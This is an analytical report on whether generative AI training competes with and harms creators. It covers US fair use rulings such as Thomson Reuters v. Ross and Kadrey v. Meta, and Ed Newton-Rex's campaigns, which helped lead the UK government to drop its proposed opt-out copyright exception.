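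In music, the supply of AI tracks has grown much faster than their audience. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reported that the streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in July 2026, up from about 50,000 the previous November. But these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), and up to 85% of the streams they got in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, so people may listen to them more on other services. Fraudulent streams can still cost musicians money where services divide a fixed pool of royalties by streams.

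So generative AI does compete with human work, though how much varies by field. But requiring consent may not prevent the harm. Stable Audio was trained on music licensed from the AudioSparx library, but a filmmaker who uses it may still not hire a composer. If the composer's work was not in that library, the composer loses the job and gets nothing from the license. A model trained entirely on public domain works could also replace composers, without its developer paying anyone for the music.

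Licensing would still help rights holders by giving them a share of the money and letting them refuse permission. Refusals might make the competing models worse or more expensive, though how much worse depends on whether developers can find enough other data. Newton-Rex's argument therefore supports the claim that developers should pay for the works they use better than it supports the claim that a licensing rule would protect creative jobs.

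### How have courts treated the argument?

American judges consider competition under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work. In early 2025, Newton-Rex could point out that the only US court to have decided the question for AI training had ruled for the rights holder.

That case was *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross sold a search engine for lawyers that it trained on about 25,000 memos pairing legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. Contractors had drawn many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the district court found the use was not transformative because Ross was building a competing research tool. The court also found that the tool could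 replace Westlaw, and it considered a potential market for AI training data.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Music Business Worldwide noted that the opinion binds the federal district courts in that circuit.

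The ruling gives Newton-Rex only limited support. Ross's system was not generative and could only return passages from existing opinions. It also competed directly with the product Ross had copied from, while a chatbot rarely competes so directly with a novel it was trained on. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

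Two California judges had already ruled on generative AI in June 2025. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and ruled that the training in their cases was fair use, but they disagreed about competition.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Anthropic still faced liability for building a library from pirated books, and the case has since settled.

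In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison "inapt" because a language model lets one person produce vast amounts of text. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* describes his alternative theory, market dilution, in which a model can harm authors by flooding the market with books that readers buy instead of theirs, even if those books copy nothing. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. His reasoning is very close to the argument in Newton-Rex's resignation letter.

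The authors in *Kadrey* lost anyway because they barely argued dilution and had no real evidence of it, while Meta had data showing no effect on their sales. According to Mass Law Blog, future plaintiffs would need to show that the developer's model produces competing works, that these reach the market at scale, and that readers choose them over the plaintiff's books. They would also have to show that the model's advantage comes from the plaintiff's expression and not from public domain material, and would need to measure the effect with sales or price data.

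The freelancing study would not meet that standard, because it measures jobs without connecting them to any particular work in the training data. The requirement about public domain material is especially difficult for Newton-Rex's argument, because if a model would have competed just as well without the plaintiff's book, copying the book did not cause the harm.

Rights holders also claim a more direct loss, the license fees that developers would have paid. By early 2025, Newton-Rex had counted 21 announced deals between generative AI companies and major rights holders that were known to cover training. He argued that a broad exception would undermine this market. This argument can be circular, because a developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. Chhabria rejected the argument for this reason, although the U.S. Copyright Office had treated lost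 licensing opportunities as a serious harm in a report the month before.

Both kinds of harm are at issue in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, where the defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief that strong licensing markets for training already exist. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licenses bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market. He also calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that individual copyrights are badly suited to address, though he accepts that some indirect forms of substitution may count. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026.

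## What did the Statement on AI Training and the later protests achieve?

While the American cases went through the courts, Newton-Rex also tried to influence lawmakers, mostly by showing them how many creators objected to unlicensed training. He began with the Statement on AI Training, a single sentence released on 22 October 2024. In it, he called "the unlicensed use of creative works for training generative AI" a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of the people behind those works, and wrote that it "must not be permitted".

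### What did people sign?

The Authors Guild called the Statement "intentionally short and simple" when asking people to sign. Signatories did not have to agree on who must grant a license or whether it must be paid for. A license from a record label would be enough even if the musicians had not agreed, as with Fairly Trained's certificate, and so would a free license. The Statement does not name a country or law, or specify whether courts, legislatures or the companies themselves should stop unlicensed training. Taken literally, it is stricter than Newton-Rex's own proposals, which would let researchers train on copyrighted work for non-commercial purposes.

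The statement's vagueness probably helped it spread, because a publisher and a novelist could both sign it even if they disagreed about how to divide the money from a license.

The Statement launched with about 10,500 signatories, according to the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for news publishers that signed it. A day later it had over 15,000, including more than 1,000 music creators, according to Complete Music Update's *1000+ music creators back statement* (2024). Happening Media's *Statement Against the Unlicensed Use of Works in AI Training* reported just under 30,000 in less than a week. Growth then slowed. In February 2025 Newton-Rex told the UK government that more than 40,000 people had signed, and later that year Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI training harms creators and society, argues AI pioneer* reported nearly 50,000.

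The signatories included the artists Hans Haacke and Amoako Boafo, the novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Margaret Drabble, the actors Julianne Moore and Kevin Bacon, and all five members of Radiohead (The Art Newspaper, 2024). Academics also signed, including the physicist Jim Al-Khalili (NISO, *On the Topic of Training Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). So did the Association of American Publishers and the British Copyright Council, and the Authors Guild was one of many organizations that helped collect signatures.

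An open list like this is good evidence that people across the arts share the objection and that famous ones will put their names to it. It doesn't reliably show what most creators think, because those who disagreed or didn't care had nothing to sign, and the organizations collecting names already opposed unlicensed training. Polls can measure that better. Newton-Rex told Publishers Weekly about an AI Policy Institute poll in which 74% of respondents thought AI companies should pay rights holders for training. But majority support for payment doesn't settle who should receive it or whether an opt-out would be enough.

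### The UK's opt-out proposal

On 17 December 2024, eight weeks after the Statement, the UK government opened a consultation proposing a copyright exception for data mining. The exception would cover the training of commercial AI models, and it gave the Statement's signatories a specific policy to oppose.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the exception would have worked. A developer could have copied a work without a license if it had lawful access, for example because the work was free to read online or through a paid subscription, and if the rights holder had not opted out. For online works, rights holders would have had to opt out using a machine-readable signal. The exception covered only copying, so developers would still have needed permission to make the works available to the public. The government paired the exception with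 a promise of more transparency about training data.

Ministers wanted rights holders to control their work and developers to have easy access to large amounts of it. Which aim the exception served depended on how many rights holders opted out. If most did, developers would still have needed licenses for much of the valuable material. If few did, perhaps because opting out was too difficult, the exception would have worked almost as if there were no opt-out. Rights holders said that anyone trying to sell a license would then be "competing with free". The government admitted that it could not forecast which would happen.

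AI companies disagreed about the proposal too. Google supported a modified version and pointed to robots.txt as an existing way to give rights holders "choice and control". The trade body techUK said some of its members saw the exception as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep the UK competitive. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run, then remove works and retrain. Several developers of large models wanted a broad exception instead, because they thought an easy opt-out would give the proposed exception little practical effect.

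### The silent album

Newton-Rex responded with *Is This What We Want?*, an album of 12 recordings of empty studios and concert spaces. The recordings represent the effect the musicians expected the proposal to have on their livelihoods. The track titles together form the sentence "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Richards reports in *1000 artists including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn join silent AI protest* that more than 1,000 musicians took credit as co-writers, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox. The profits go to the charity Help Musicians.

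In Hot Press' *Kate Bush and Annie Lennox among 1000 UK musicians on silent album* (2025), Newton-Rex said the proposal would give musicians' life's work to AI companies "for free". His description omits the proposal's opt-out, which he did not think would protect musicians.

The album got plenty of attention, some of it mocking. The New Statesman (2025) agreed with the sentiment but called the album a stunt with a "not particularly catchy" slogan, and joked that an 80-piece orchestra had helped to make up the numbers. The album's commercial success is easy to overstate. An update on its website, *Vinyl release, with bonus track from Paul McCartney*, says it peaked at no. 38 in the "UK album charts", but Cliffipedia's *Is This What We Want?* specifies the Albums Downloads Chart, which excludes streaming and physical sales.

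The album came out on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, so it can't have prompted many responses. Newton-Rex had tried more directly to prompt them by putting his own answers online with a link to the government's form.

### How did people respond to the consultation?

The government received 11,520 responses. It asked people to choose between four options.

| Option | Would commercial training need a license? | Share of respondents |
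|---|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | Yes | 10% |
| Strengthen copyright | Yes, in all cases | 81% |
| Broad exception | No | Very few |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | Only for works whose owners had opted out | 3% |

The first two options are more similar than they appear. Many people who chose to strengthen copyright were content with the existing law and mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had used, so that rights holders could enforce that law. Together, the two options attracted 91% of respondents.

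Like the signature count, that figure does not measure public opinion. Most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries. Many repeated or adapted templates that organizations and individuals had handed out, and the government counted each of these responses separately. One widely used template contained the argument that the exception would hurt small creators most because they were the least likely to opt out. Newton-Rex made the same argument, but so did several trade bodies, so the similarity does not show who wrote the template.

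Still, ministers learned from the consultation that their proposal, which they had presented as a compromise, had few committed supporters on either side.

### The dispute in Parliament

Meanwhile, Parliament was considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a broad law on the use of data. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, led the push there for amendments requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Lords voted for such amendments several times, but the House of Commons, where the government had a majority, rejected them.

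In April 2025, that dispute was unresolved and the government still preferred the opt-out. In a pessimistic column for the Hollywood Reporter, *Creators Are Losing the AI Copyright Battle. We Have to Keep Fighting*, Newton-Rex (2025) wrote that the conflict over training data might be "the defining struggle of this generation for the media industries".

The bill became law in June without a duty to disclose training data. As part of a compromise, the Act required the government to publish a report on AI and copyright (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). It also required an economic assessment. The report was due within nine months of the Act passing (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). This was a modest concession, but it meant that ministers could not leave the question unanswered for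 long.

### The empty book and the government's report

Newton-Rex timed his next protest for the end of those nine months. *Don't Steal This Book* appeared on 10 March 2026, the opening day of the London Book Fair. It lists nearly 10,000 authors and is otherwise blank. Euronews (2026) named Kazuo Ishiguro, Richard Osman, Alan Moore and Malorie Blackman among them, and quoted the campaign's demand that AI companies pay for books "like everyone else". The MP Valerie Vaz wrote in a piece also titled *Don't Steal This Book* (2026) that the Publishers Association promoted the book on its stand. Oxford University Press said in *Emphasizing our expertise and community at London Book Fair 2026* (2026) that it also backed the campaign.

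Eight days later the UK Government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. It promised not to reform copyright until it was confident that a change would help both the economy and the public. Fairhurst said the government had "essentially binned" all of its options and decided to wait.

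This was a partial success for Newton-Rex. Commercial developers who copy works in the UK still need a license, as he believes the law already required. The government also proposed to end copyright protection for works made entirely by computer, while keeping it for works that people make with AI's help. This is close to his demand that nobody own a work made just by prompting a model.

He got much less on disclosure. The government agreed that transparency helps rights holders, but it planned only to develop best practice with industry, which might inform legislation later. It also decided not to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, because it was concerned that developers might delay their models in the UK or withdraw them, which would hurt the many British start-ups that build on them.

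That second decision limits what the campaign won. Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so keeping British law as it was did not stop them from training on British work. The law matters more for smaller British companies that train existing models further on specialist material, since they are less able to move that work abroad. It can also matter when an AI service copies articles in the UK to answer a user's question. Newton-Rex's gloomy verdict of April 2025 therefore looks wrong about the British proposal but still reasonable about what the largest developers do.

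Even where the law requires a license, creators may struggle to sell one. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual creators, said few deals had benefited them and that the payments would be very small.

### How much did Newton-Rex's campaign contribute?

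Some of the press gave artists most of the credit for the government's reversal. A BBC headline, listed in beSpacific's *Report and impact assessment on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was "Government backtracks on AI and copyright after outcry from major artists". Newton-Rex had organized much of that outcry, and the government cited the strength of opposition as a reason for the change.

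But many others also opposed the exception, including UK Music, the Publishers Association and the Motion Picture Association in their responses. Britain's national and regional newspapers ran coordinated front pages with the slogan "Make it Fair", part of a separate campaign described in Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”*. Kidron and her allies in the Lords did the parliamentary work that led to the report. AI developers' doubts also weakened the proposal, since many of them considered the exception useless and there was little reason to fight the creative industries over it.

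The empty book probably came too late to change a long report due the following week, but the Statement and the album came early enough to matter, and they gave journalists and politicians well-known names to mention. In ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, referred to Elton John and Paul McCartney as well as protesting authors. But she said she had been struck by how widely creators shared the concern, beyond the famous critics.

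Most likely, Newton-Rex made the opposition more visible and the proposal more embarrassing to defend, while others turned that opposition into votes and formal submissions. Nobody can say whether the government would have dropped the exception without him.

### Since the report

The government has moved slowly since March 2026. In August it replied to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition that Newton-Rex did not start, which had more than 10,000 signatures and called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government did not offer such a duty. It again referred to best practice, which ministers were considering as part of a review of how creators can control their work.

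In an October letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked the minister for creative industries which department now led on the subject after a government reorganization. She also asked when the review would appear and what had happened to the government's planned summer consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face).

The courts may act sooner. Getty's appeal against Stability AI reached the Court of Appeal in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

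Although Britain dropped its plan for an opt-out exception, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported in October on a leaked Australian plan for a similar one.
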